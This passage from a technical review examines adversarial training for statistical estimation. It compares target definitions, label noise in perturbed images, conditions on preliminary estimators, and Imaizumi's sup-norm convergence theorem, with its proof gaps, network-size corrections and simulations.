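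The opposite also happens. Suppose the right answer for a random string of bits is "yes" only if ten particular bits are all 1, but a learned rule answers "yes" only if those ten and 90 others are all 1. The rule nearly always answers "no", and an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change its answer, so it looks very robust under the two definitions that refer to the original input. But flipping about five bits is usually enough to make "yes" the right answer, while the rule still answers "no". Diochnos and colleagues proved bounds that show this pattern for such rules, and they recommend the error-region definition as the default.

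Despite that recommendation, most work uses the label at the original input because the data set contains it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the error-region definition because perturbed points usually have no labels, which makes the risk impossible to measure. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of the constant-in-the-ball definition but prefer the exact one, since a perfect classifier should not count as vulnerable. Their theory assumes an oracle that determines whether a region contains a mistake. The preprocessed objective uses the estimate Ŷ in place of the oracle, so its reliability depends on how accurate Ŷ is.

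Such a substitute has limits. Gourdeau (2023) explains in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that some guarantees for ordinary accuracy hold for every distribution of inputs, but no learner can match them for exact-in-the-ball robustness. Imaizumi's positive result is compatible with this because it assumes a continuous true function and data throughout the domain.

One objection to perturbed-point targets is that they let the model's output change wherever f\* changes. A model that matches f\* everywhere is as steep as f\*, so in the example an attacker with radius 1 can still move the prediction by 1. If the attacker has tampered with a reading, that whole change is error. The best defence against tampering is then a function other than f\*, and other methods compute that function directly from a preliminary estimate.

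Forcing the output to stay constant is wrong where f\* changes, and it can add substantial error. At radius 1, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.5 reduces the error from tampering only from 1.00 to 0.90, while the squared error on untouched inputs rises from 0 to 0.25. The choice of target should therefore depend on whether a perturbation changes the right answer. The noisy recorded target is a poor choice in either case. At radius 0.5, training on it doubles the error from tampering compared with the true slope, and at radius 1 it makes the model ignore the input without protecting it from tampering.

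### Leaving out perturbations that change the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) worked out a compromise for classifiers in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They compare the model with a reference labeller, such as a person. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference labeller gives the same label before and after it and the model's prediction goes from right to wrong. If the reference label changes, the model incurs no adversarial penalty, whatever it predicts. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes perturbations that change the true label, as well as those that take the input outside the domain.

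Suggala and colleagues proved that if the reference labeller always picks the most probable class, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of their adversarial error gives a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. The proof assumes unlimited data and no restrictions on the classifier. Under the usual definition of adversarial error, the same result needs a margin: almost no input may lie within the perturbation radius of a point whose most probable class is different. Without this margin, putting enough weight on adversarial error makes the classifier that minimises the combined error less accurate.

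They illustrated this with points from two squares that are two units apart, so the margin is 1, with 30% of the labels wrong in each square. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points with these noisy labels kept the lowest possible error, 30%, up to a radius of 1, beyond which the error could rise. Label noise alone did no harm here, whereas in the regression example it halved the slope at radius 0.5. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of its output, which doesn't change when the slope shrinks.

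Excluding perturbations that change the true value would not work in regression, because almost any perturbation changes it at least slightly, and almost nothing would be left to train on. Evaluating the estimate at the perturbed input keeps these perturbations and adjusts the target to account for the change.

Suggala and colleagues left the design of a training algorithm to future work, but one of their suggestions was to replace the true labeller with a "teacher" network trained beforehand on plenty of labelled data, which is close to using a preliminary estimate. They also note that if the reference labeller is imperfect, putting more weight on adversarial error pulls the classifier towards the labeller's mistakes, much as the line in the example inherited a slope of 1.05.

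Whether this choice matters for image data depends on how often a perturbation changes the label. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 lacks the required margin for perturbations larger than 0.1 per pixel value, about three times the usual radius. They consider the question unresolved at the usual radius.

### When perturbed images inherit their labels

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that an inherited label can be wrong even if the class has not changed. They treat the correct label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. A perturbation that makes a clear picture of a cat more ambiguous might lower the probability of "cat" from 100% to 90%. If every such image keeps the label "cat", about 10% of the labels are noise by their measure, although "cat" is still the best single answer. This is a weaker sense of "wrong"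 than labelling a cat as a dog.

They proved a lower bound on the amount of this noise in a training set of N perturbed images. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at least

(h/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (h²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here q is the average probability of the recorded label given the unperturbed image, L limits how fast that probability can change, and σₘ and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature within the perturbation region. For small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original label is certain, q equals 1 and the bound is uninformative. The bound also requires σₘ to be positive, meaning that the probability curves in every direction in pixel space. This is a strong assumption because many changes to an image don't affect its class, so the experiments are more important than the theorem.

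Dong and colleagues used these to argue that inherited labels cause robust overfitting, the late loss of robustness on test images:

- They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained classifier, and then trained a new network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. At a radius of 16/255 the network overfitted clearly, while on the unperturbed images it did not.
- Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting even at a radius of 80/255, so changing the inputs is not enough by itself.
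- In adversarial training, overfitting weakened at smaller radii and on images that other models classified with confidence, as the bound would suggest.
- When they trained a large network for 1,000 epochs, its robust test error rose and then fell again. Researchers had previously reported this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, only in ordinary training, usually with many wrong labels.

These results fit the explanation but do not settle it, because adversarial perturbations differ from Gaussian noise in more than their effect on class probabilities. They also follow patterns that a classifier has learned, and a new network could overfit to those patterns.

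Their remedy is a perturbed-point target for classification. They first train a classifier adversarially in the usual way and freeze it. They then train a second network of the same design, and the label for each perturbed image x′ is

λ × (frozen classifier's probabilities at x′) + (1 − λ) × (inherited label).

A temperature T divides the frozen classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities, so values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. Their attack still searches for the x′ that maximises the loss on the recorded label, and they use the estimate only in the weight update. Imaizumi's objective uses the estimate in both the search and the weight update.

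The frozen classifier can be over- or underconfident, so Dong and colleagues choose T and λ by how well the mixture predicts the labels of attacked validation images. Those labels come from the unattacked originals, so the calibration relies on the kind of inherited label that the method is meant to replace. The calibration also uses the same T and λ for all images. Dong and colleagues tested this choice by blending pairs of CIFAR-10 images so that the correct class probabilities were known, and found that the best settings for individual images fell mostly in a fairly narrow range.

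The next table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks at radius 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. The fixed mixture is an earlier method with T = 2 and λ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the calibrated values were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8.

| Data set | Labels for perturbed images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Ordinary accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
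| CIFAR-10 | Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 84.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed mixture | 48.76% | 46.33% | 85.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibrated mixture | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Inherited | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed mixture | 25.77% | 23.58% | 60.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Calibrated mixture | 26.36% | 26.24% | 59.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Inherited | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fixed mixture | 17.86% | 17.18% | 48.28% |
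| Tiny-ImageNet | Calibrated mixture | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.56% |

The calibrated mixture almost eliminates robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it adds 7.4 percentage points of robust accuracy at the end of training, but only 1.7 points at the best checkpoint. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time therefore gives most of the same benefit. However, ordinary and robust accuracy often peak at different times, so the best checkpoint for robust accuracy may not be the best for ordinary accuracy.

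Dong and colleagues also found similar gains with larger networks and under three other attacks. With WRN-34-10, a much wider network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.29% to 54.17% at the best checkpoint. With TRADES it rose only from 48.50% to 48.75%. The smaller gain is unsurprising because the TRADES penalty does not impose the recorded label on the perturbed image.

They also added calibration to a stronger method that combined the fixed mixture with a second teacher and averaged the network's weights over training. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (50.03% against 49.98%), but it raised the best robust accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from 47.88% to 50.58%. All the CIFAR-10 figures are far below the 75.28% reached by the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, so they do not show whether relabelling would help the strongest classifiers.

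The method requires a second full training run, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that calibration improves the labels only on average. Their comparisons also don't show where the benefit comes from, because they vary the temperature and the mixing weight but never evaluate the same frozen classifier at the original image x instead of the perturbed image x′. Zhang and colleagues found, by flipping labels at random, that less certain labels can reduce robust overfitting even when they contain no information about the perturbed image. Training with the frozen classifier's probabilities at x, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gain comes from evaluating it at x′.

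## Conditions the preliminary estimate must satisfy

Adversarial training copies the preliminary estimate Ŷ into the network, errors included. Imaizumi's theory therefore places its demands on Ŷ, and leaves open how the analyst computes it. Assumption 3 of the theory lists three conditions:

1. Ŷ is continuous.
2. The largest value of |Ŷ(x)| over the domain has a bounded second moment, meaning that the expectation of its square is at most a constant V².
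3. The expected squared sup-norm error, E[sup |Ŷ(x) − f\*(x)|²], is at most ζₙ², and ζₙ goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

The third condition is the most important, and ζₙ² reappears as a term in the network's final error bound. If f\* is bounded, the third condition also implies the second, because Ŷ can then be very large only where its error is very large. The first condition guarantees that a worst input exists for the search to find.

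### Inputs everywhere, and sometimes fresh data

The density of the inputs must also stay above some positive constant throughout the unit cube. Peng and Yang explain that this ensures there are enough observations around every point to estimate f\* there. The theory also uses the condition to ensure that training exposes the network's errors wherever they are. Suppose the gap between the network and f\* is largest at a point z. The attack can reach z from any training input within h of z, so the average worst-case squared gap is at least the squared gap at z times the probability that an input falls within h of z. The density condition keeps that probability above a constant times h^d. Without it, z could lie where no attack reaches. Training would then never compare the network with Ŷ at z, so even a perfect Ŷ would not help.

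The density may vary, but the preliminary estimate is less accurate where the density is low. In *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022) proved that a least-squares fit attains the best possible local rate without any tuning, and that this rate is slower where the density is lower. Roughly, a region with density p has an effective sample of np observations. With one coordinate and β = 1, the error is about 100^(1/3), or 4.6, times as large in a region with a hundredth of the usual density. The region with the lowest density therefore tends to determine ζₙ.

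For squared loss, the analyst may compute Ŷ from the same data later used to train the network, because the proof bounds the effect of Ŷ's error at every perturbed input by the sup-norm error, whichever data produced Ŷ. Imaizumi also covers other losses, such as the absolute gap |Ŷ(x′) − f(x′)|, but for these Ŷ must be independent of the training sample. The proof for these losses holds Ŷ fixed and treats the losses at the n training inputs as independent draws. They would not be independent if Ŷ were computed from those inputs.

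Randomly splitting the data, then fitting Ŷ on one half and training the network on the other, satisfies this requirement. With β = 1 and one coordinate, halving the data makes the squared error of Ŷ about 1.6 times as large but does not change the rate. The second half does not need targets, because the preprocessed objective uses only the inputs Xᵢ and the function Ŷ. An analyst with unlabelled inputs from the same distribution can therefore fit Ŷ to every labelled pair and train the network on the unlabelled inputs.

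One reason to use these other losses is heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are common. But the noise reaches the network only through Ŷ, so if an outlier has distorted Ŷ and the network can reproduce Ŷ, an absolute loss in the second stage will not remove the distortion. The analyst has to guard against outliers when computing Ŷ.

### Estimates that fail

An estimate that is accurate on average but has a narrow spike fails the third condition, and the search for the worst input finds the spike.

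An interpolating estimate, which passes through every recorded target, fails because it copies all the noise, including the largest value in the sample. Among a thousand Gaussian noise values, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and this maximum grows slowly with sample size. Averaging over a small, fixed number of neighbours, k, only divides the largest error from noise by a constant. With k = 3, that error is still about two standard deviations. For it to shrink to zero, k must grow faster than log n, where n is the sample size. Imaizumi's simulations used k = 3 at every sample size, so they did not strictly meet the theory's condition.

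Even with a good choice of k, the k-nearest-neighbour estimate violates the continuity condition, because it is piecewise constant and jumps wherever the set of neighbours changes. It is nevertheless Imaizumi's first example of a suitable estimate. Replacing Ŷ(x) with the average of Ŷ over a small ball of radius r around x fixes this, because the average changes continuously as the ball moves. The error of the average is at most the old sup-norm error plus C r^β, the most f\* can change within distance r. For the running example, f\*(x) = 2x, a radius of 0.001 adds at most 0.002. In general, a radius of n^(−1/(2β+d)) or less leaves the rate unchanged. Evaluating Ŷ on a fine grid and interpolating between the grid points works equally well, for the same reason.

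The theory may not require smoothing Ŷ. The proof uses continuity to ensure that the maximum over each perturbation region exists, but the same inequalities hold if the supremum (the least upper bound) replaces the maximum. Smoothing still helps in practice because it gives Ŷ a useful gradient for the search to follow.

### Nearest neighbours, splines and wavelets

The best number of neighbours, k, balances bias against noise. For example, suppose f\*(x) = 2x, with n = 1000 evenly spaced inputs on the unit interval and noise with standard deviation 0.1. At x = 0 all the neighbours lie to the right, which biases their average upward by about k/n.

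| Neighbours k | Bias at x = 0 | Standard deviation of the averaged noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The largest noise error anywhere in the interval is two to three times the figure in the last column, so a k of around 30 is a reasonable compromise here. In the middle of the interval, neighbours on opposite sides of a point largely cancel each other's bias. A point at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so this cancellation fails however smooth the function is, and the sup-norm guarantee for nearest neighbours stops improving at β = 1.

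Jiang's guarantee assumes sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, whereas Imaizumi's regression model assumes only finite variance. The difference matters in high dimensions. With seven coordinates and β = 1, the recommended k grows only like n^(2/9), while noise with barely finite variance can produce outliers that grow almost like √n, so dividing such an outlier by k does not make it vanish.

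Jiang's bound also holds with high probability, whereas Assumption 3 concerns an expectation. This gap is easier to close because an average of targets cannot exceed the largest target, which grows very slowly with the sample size under sub-Gaussian noise. The rare cases where the bound fails therefore add little to the expectation.

The theorem's constants are also so large that, for uniform inputs on the unit interval and 95% confidence, no k satisfies both its lower and upper limits until the sample reaches about 115,000 points. Nearest neighbours can work well with far fewer points, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

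Splines can exploit more smoothness. In *Supremum Norm Posterior Contraction and Credible Sets for Nonparametric Multivariate Regression*, Yoo and Ghosal (2014) write the unknown function as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping bumps made from pieces of polynomials. They give the weights a normal prior and update it with the data. The posterior mean is continuous and easy to compute, since it is a linear function of the recorded targets plus a constant.

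Yoo and Ghosal proved that the posterior concentrates around f\* at the minimax rate for sup-norm error. Imaizumi uses the square of this rate as ζₙ² for the posterior mean, for any β > 0, but Yoo and Ghosal's conditions are narrower. They treat β as known, because it determines how many basis functions to use. They also prove their results for fixed inputs, whereas Imaizumi's model has random inputs. Their extension to random inputs requires β > d/2, so with seven coordinates f\* would need smoothness above 3.5.

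Yoo and Ghosal's simulations also show that tuning an estimate for average accuracy can leave it inaccurate at a point an adversary would find. They estimated a function on the unit interval with a sharp bend near x = 0.3 and chose the number of bumps by leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the setting that best predicts omitted targets on average. They also computed an interval for the function's value at each point, with a nominal level that rose from 95% at 100 observations to 99.75% at 2,000. At the bend, these intervals missed the true value in every run, at every sample size. Yoo and Ghosal suggest that cross-validation smoothed too much there because the function is much smoother elsewhere.

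An analyst cannot observe the sup-norm error directly because f\* is unknown, but Yoo and Ghosal's method also gives a band meant to contain the whole function. In the same simulations, the half-width of the 95% band fell from 0.235 with 100 observations to 0.098 with 2,000, a factor of 2.4, which is close to the 2.3 expected from the rate for β = 1. The band contained the entire function in 85% of runs at the smallest sample size and 97% at the largest. The band could serve as a rough check on Ŷ before adversarial training begins.

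Imaizumi's third example is a wavelet estimator, which builds the function from short waves of different widths and positions. It is intended for functions in a Besov space, where smoothness can vary from place to place. An exponent p controls how concentrated the roughness may be, with smaller values allowing more concentration. Imaizumi gives ζₙ² as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, for any p with β > d/p.

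Imaizumi's rate appears too fast when p is finite. With one coordinate, β = 2 and p = 1, the smoothness condition roughly limits the function's total bending. A bump of width w and height w satisfies this limit however narrow it is. About nw observations fall on the bump, so with noise of standard deviation 1, no estimator can reliably detect it when nw × w² is about 1, which gives w = n^(−1/3). The worst-case squared sup-norm error is therefore at least of order n^(−2/3), whereas Imaizumi's formula gives n^(−4/5).

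Wavelets still qualify as preliminary estimates because their error goes to zero, but the relevant smoothness is β − d/p instead of β. In this example β − d/p is 1, and nearest neighbours already attain the rate n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors. The known advantage of wavelets over linear methods for such functions is in mean squared error.

### A neural network as the preliminary estimate

A first network fitted by least squares is the obvious choice for Ŷ, and it is continuous, but it may not converge quickly in the sup norm. Imaizumi proposed adversarial training because least-squares networks lacked a general sup-norm guarantee. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, that some of these networks converge slowly. Their result covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative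 inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, at sizes that give the best possible rate for mean squared error. Even with uniform inputs, bounded noise and a true function of smoothness 2 or more, the worst-case sup-norm error of these networks shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)).

With β = 2 and seven coordinates, these networks need at least 10,000 times as much data to cut the squared sup-norm error tenfold, while an estimator that attains the minimax rate needs about 560 times as much.

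If the network's slope is capped, its largest gap from f\* converges to zero whenever its mean squared error does, though the convergence can be slow. Ordinary training does not impose such a cap. With the cap, if the gap reaches a at some point, it stays above a/2 within a ball whose radius is proportional to a, so the mean squared error is at least of order a^(d+2). The resulting guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With seven coordinates and all constants set to 1, a mean squared error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the largest gap is below about 0.36.

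Ding and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the kink in the ReLU function, which prevents the network from exploiting higher smoothness. But Imaizumi's networks also use ReLU units, and they reach the minimax rate when trained adversarially on a good enough Ŷ. The slow rate therefore comes from fitting ReLU networks to noisy targets by least squares, not from the ReLU units alone.

Ding and colleagues address this by using smooth activation functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which many large language models already contain. Their convergence rate depends on how the true function is composed of simpler ones. Each component has a smoothness β and a number of inputs t, and γ is the smallest ratio β/t among the components. With light-tailed noise, the squared rate is close to n^(−γ/(γ+1)), up to logarithms. The total number of coordinates does not appear in the exponent. They also cover Huber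 regression, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones linearly, so their results offer a preliminary estimate for heavy-tailed noise.

The theorem rests on an assumption about derivatives that Ding and colleagues do not fully verify. It requires all derivatives, of every order, of the network that best approximates f\* to stay within certain limits throughout the domain. Their proof that approximating networks with such limits exist leaves out a small part of the domain. The theorem's guarantee concerns the largest error anywhere, which could occur in the omitted part. The theorem also restricts the fit to networks within those limits, which ordinary training does not enforce.

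The simulations support the direction of the result. They used eight input coordinates, heavy-tailed noise and very small networks, four layers deep and four units wide, and approximated the sup-norm error by the largest error at 10,000 random points. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions for one noise distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) and one setting of the Huber loss.

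| Network | L2 error, n = 512 | Sup-norm error, n = 512 | L2 error, n = 2,048 | Sup-norm error, n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 1.51 |
| SiLU | 0.72 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| SiLU, residual | 0.62 | 2.01 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

At the larger sample size, the L2 errors are fairly similar, but the sup-norm errors differ more. Part of the residual network's advantage comes from its design rather than its smooth units. Even its sup-norm error is large for a preliminary estimate, since the true function's values span a range of only about 4. Adversarial training on this Ŷ would fit the second network to targets that are wrong by up to a quarter of that range.

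A first network that meets Assumption 3 already has the kind of accuracy that the second stage is supposed to deliver. The case for a second stage is therefore stronger when Ŷ is another kind of estimate, such as a nearest-neighbour average, that the analyst wants to convert into a network.

### The price of dimension

At the minimax rate, reducing the squared sup-norm error tenfold requires 10^((2β+d)/(2β)) times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares this with the guarantee for smooth networks.

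| Estimate and true function | d = 1 | d = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, β = 1 | 32 times | 32,000 times |
| B-splines, β = 4 | 13 times | 75 times |
| Smooth network, β = 1, no special structure | 100 times | 100 million times |
| Smooth network, sum of one-variable functions with β = 1 | 100 times | 100 times |

An analyst who has a thousand observations in seven coordinates and knows only that f\* has a bounded slope would need about 32 million observations to improve the estimate tenfold. Far fewer are enough if f\* is smoother or has a simple structure, and the analyst correctly assumes so. Without simple structure, the guarantee for smooth networks is much worse than the one for nearest neighbours.

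A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with β = 1 the multiplier is 10^1537. A sup-norm guarantee over the entire cube of possible images is therefore unattainable unless f\* is extremely smooth or simple.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Real images occupy a tiny part of that cube. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension m, Jiang's rate for nearest neighbours depends on m instead of d. For a two-dimensional surface in seven coordinates, cutting the squared error tenfold takes 100 times as much data instead of 32,000 times as much. But the inputs then have no density on the cube, so Imaizumi's density condition fails. Jiang's bound covers only points on the surface, and an attack that can change every coordinate will usually move the input off it.

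Suppose the inputs in the running example have a second coordinate that is always 0.5, so they lie on a line in the unit square. The attack moves the input (0.30, 0.50) to (0.28, 0.52). The nearest training inputs are around (0.28, 0.50), so the nearest-neighbour target is about 0.56, the same as if the second coordinate had not changed. The target follows f\* when the input moves along the line but stays fixed when it moves directly away from the line. This is sensible if departures from the line carry no information about the target, as is usually true of faint speckle on a photograph.

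The data cannot be used to check whether the preliminary estimate is sensible off the line, because f\* is an average over cases with the same input and no cases exist there. Another estimator would give different values at those points. In a B-spline fit with independent priors for the weights, for example, a basis function that covers no training inputs keeps its prior weight. Two estimates could therefore agree everywhere the data lie and still give the network different targets at most of the points the attack reaches.

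Data scattered around the surface satisfy the density condition in theory but not in practice. If the density away from the surface is a millionth of the average, a sample of a million points has an effective size of about one in that region.

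## The convergence theorem for neural networks trained on preprocessed targets

Imaizumi proved that a neural network trained on perturbed-point targets converges to the true function f\* at every point of the input domain if the preliminary estimate Ŷ does too. The result covers ReLU networks with L layers, at most W units per layer and outputs limited to a fixed range. The fitted network f̂ is the exact minimiser of the preprocessed objective, and Imaizumi does not analyse whether gradient training finds it.

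Theorem 2 shows that the expected squared sup-norm error of f̂ goes to zero, but it gives no rate. It assumes that f\* is continuous, that the input density stays above a positive constant on the unit cube, and that Ŷ satisfies Assumption 3. The result holds for a suitable choice of L and W whose product grows more slowly than n.

Theorem 3 also assumes that f\* has smoothness β, and gives a bound for all sufficiently large n:

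E[sup |f̂(x) − f\*(x)|²] ≤ C h^(−d) [(WL)² log(WL) log n / n + (WL)^(−4β/d) + h^(−d) ζₙ²].

The constant C depends on β, d, the input density and the range of the functions, but not on n, h or the size of the network.

### Three sources of error

The term (WL)² log(WL) log n / n measures network complexity. A larger class of networks contains more functions that fit well around the training inputs and badly elsewhere. Doubling WL makes this term slightly more than four times as large.

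The term (WL)^(−4β/d) is the approximation error, which remains even with the best network of the given size. Imaizumi takes it from earlier approximation theory, which shows that some network comes within a constant times (WL)^(−2β/d) of f\* everywhere. With β = 1, doubling WL divides the squared error by 16 when the input has one coordinate, but only by about 1.5 when it has seven.

The term h^(−d) ζₙ² comes from the error of the preliminary estimate. It does not depend on W or L, so changing the network cannot reduce it.

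### From an average to a maximum

Training minimises an average over inputs, but the theorem bounds a maximum. The lemma that connects them applies to any continuous function g that is never negative. If g is largest at the point z, then

E[max of g within h of X] ≥ g(z) × P(X lies within h of z).

As with the density condition, this holds because the attack can reach z from every input within h of it, and all other inputs contribute at least zero. If g is the squared error (f̂ − f\*)², the right-hand side is at least a constant times h^d times the squared sup-norm error.

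For uniform inputs and the ℓ∞ norm, the probability that an input falls within h of z is (2h)^d if z is at least h from every face of the cube, and h^d if z is a corner, so the constant is 1. With h = 1/8, an average worst-case squared error of 0.001 guarantees a sup-norm error of at most 0.09 for one coordinate, but only below 46 for seven.

### The proof

The main steps are:

1. Compare f̂ with the network f that best approximates f\*. Because f̂ minimises the objective, its value is no higher than the value for f. Writing Ŷ as f\* plus an error and expanding the squares gives a bound on the average worst-case squared error of f̂ around the training inputs. The bound contains the squared approximation error, the squared error of Ŷ, and cross terms, one of which multiplies the error of Ŷ by the error of f̂.
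2. Pass from the training inputs to new inputs. The average over new inputs is at most four times the average over training inputs, plus a term of order (log N)/n. Here N is the length of a list of networks that comes within 1/n of every network in the class. Imaizumi bounds log N by a constant times (WL)² log(WL) log n, which gives the complexity term.
3. Apply the lemma, which turns the average into a maximum at the cost of a factor h^(−d).
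4. Solve for the sup-norm error s. It also appears in the cross term, so the inequality has the form s² ≤ as + b, where a includes h^(−d) ζₙ. This implies s² ≤ 3a² + 2b. Squaring a is what puts a second factor of h^(−d) in front of ζₙ².

Step 2 has a gap as printed. The bound on N allows a different list of networks for each set of evaluation points, but the argument needs a single list that works at all points, because the points used in the attack depend on the network. If the weights are unrestricted, no finite list is enough, because a network can produce an almost vertical step at any location, and two such steps at different locations differ by their full height somewhere between them.

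For squared loss, a shorter argument avoids this step. Divide the cube into cells of side h, so that h = 1/8 gives eight cells along each axis. Let a now be the approximation error of the best network, δ the largest error of Ŷ, and D the largest gap between f̂ and Ŷ. This largest gap occurs at some point z.

1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack can reach z from every training input in the same cell. If each cell contains at least a share p of the training inputs, the objective at f̂ is at least pD².
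2. The best approximating network is within a + δ of Ŷ everywhere, so its objective is at most (a + δ)².
3. Since f̂ minimises the objective, pD² ≤ (a + δ)², and therefore D ≤ (a + δ)/√p.
4. The sup-norm error of f̂ is at most D + δ.

With uniform inputs and a large sample, p is close to h^d. The squared error is then at most of order h^(−d) [(WL)^(−4β/d) + ζₙ²], plus a negligible term for samples that leave some cells nearly empty. This bound confirms Theorem 3 for squared loss and strengthens it, since the complexity term disappears and ζₙ² has one factor of h^(−d) instead of two.

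The complexity term disappears because the second stage adds no new noise. The network must match a known function, Ŷ, and once every cell contains enough inputs, the attack exposes any mismatch. Using a very large network therefore does no harm at a fixed radius.

### Choosing the size of the network

Corollary 4 turns the bound into a rate. It assumes that ζₙ² already shrinks at the minimax rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors, and chooses the network size so that the other two terms shrink equally fast. The proof sets WL to order n^(d/(4β+2d)), which gives

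(WL)²/n = n^(d/(2β+d) − 1) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) and (WL)^(−4β/d) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

All three terms then match, and the network attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

The corollary as printed gives a different size, n^(2β/(2β+d)), which matches the size in the proof only when d = 4β. With β = 1 and d = 1, the printed size would make the complexity term grow like n^(1/3) instead of shrinking.

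With β = 1 and n = 1,600, the proof uses a network size WL of about 3 for one coordinate and 18 for seven, ignoring constants. The networks in Imaizumi's simulations had three layers of width 40, so their WL was 120. At that size, the complexity term is about 318 before multiplying by h^(−d), far larger than any possible squared error for functions with values between −1 and 1. The theorem as stated therefore gives no useful guarantee for those networks.

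### How the radius enters

Imaizumi keeps h above a fixed positive number as the sample grows, so h^(−d) affects the constant but not the rate, though that constant is very large in high dimensions. The table uses h = 1/8, and its last column gives the average number of uniform inputs needed before every cell contains at least one.

| Coordinates | h^(−d) | h^(−2d) | Inputs needed to occupy every cell |
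|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 22 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 | 300 |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 4.4 trillion | 32 million |

The bound improves as the radius grows. At h = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attack can reach the whole cube from any input, so the objective is the square of the largest gap between the network and Ŷ. Ordinary adversarial training instead gets worse as the radius grows, and at a radius of 0.5 it can already produce a constant function. The drawback of a large radius in the preprocessed method is the added computation, since the search has to find the worst point in a larger region.

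The training radius also does not have to match the attacker's. If the correct output is the true value at the perturbed input, the sup-norm error bounds the error under an attack of any size. If it is the true value at the original input, an attack of radius r adds at most C r^β to the error, for β up to 1.

### Other losses and less regular functions

Proposition 6 extends the result to losses that change at a limited rate and grow at least as fast as a constant times |Ŷ(x′) − f(x′)|^q. For these losses, the guaranteed squared error is of order

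h^(−2d/q) n^(−β/(q(β+d))),

up to logarithmic factors. This is slower than the rate the proposition assumes for Ŷ. With absolute loss (q = 1), β = 1 and seven coordinates, the network's guarantee improves like n^(−1/8) and the estimate's like n^(−2/9). A tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as much data for the network, compared with 32,000 times for the estimate.

The slower rate seems to come from the proof rather than the method. For absolute loss, the cell argument gives pD ≤ a + δ, so D is at most (a + δ)/p. The network then attains the same rate as Ŷ, with a larger constant, even if Ŷ depends on the training sample.

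Imaizumi also lists the quantile loss, which normally makes a model estimate a chosen quantile of the target, such as the 90th percentile. It would not do so here, because the targets are values of Ŷ, an estimate of the conditional mean, and the loss is zero only where the network equals Ŷ.

Proposition 7 covers functions in a Besov space. It bounds the size and number of the network's nonzero weights, which also avoids the gap in the main proof. For β > d/p, where p controls how concentrated the roughness can be, it gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors if ζₙ² has that rate. As the example with narrow bumps showed, no estimator can achieve this rate over the whole class when p is finite, so the assumption on ζₙ² fails and the network converges at the slower rate of whatever preliminary estimate is available.

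### The simulations

Imaizumi tested the method on three functions:

| Coordinates | True function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 sin(4πx) − x + 0.5 |
| 2 | sin(4πx₁) + cos(2πx₂) |
| 7 | 2/(x₁ + 0.01) + 3x₄ log(x₂⁷x₃ + 0.1) + 0.1x₅⁴x₆²x₇ |

The sample sizes were 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600, and the noise variances were 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. For each combination, Imaizumi trained networks by least squares, by ordinary adversarial training, and by adversarial training on a three-nearest-neighbour estimate. Both adversarial methods used projected gradient steps with h = 1/8. Imaizumi approximated the sup-norm error by the largest error at 10,000 random points, and repeated each experiment ten times.

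With preprocessing, the error fell steadily in nearly all cases as the sample grew. Least squares generally improved more slowly, or not at all. Ordinary adversarial training sometimes kept up with the preprocessed version, which is somewhat surprising because a radius of 1/8 is a quarter of the period of sin(4πx), enough to move an input from a zero of the wave to a peak.

These results do not test the theorem closely. In seven dimensions, each perturbation region fills at most 0.25⁷ of the cube, so 1,600 of them cover less than a tenth of it. Training never compared the network with Ŷ on the rest of the cube, where most of the test points lay.

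The seven-coordinate function is also steep near x₁ = 0, where its first term rises to 200. With 1,600 inputs, the nearest neighbours of a point at that edge typically have x₁ around 0.1, where the term is about 18. The preliminary estimate is therefore usually too low by more than 100 somewhere near the edge.

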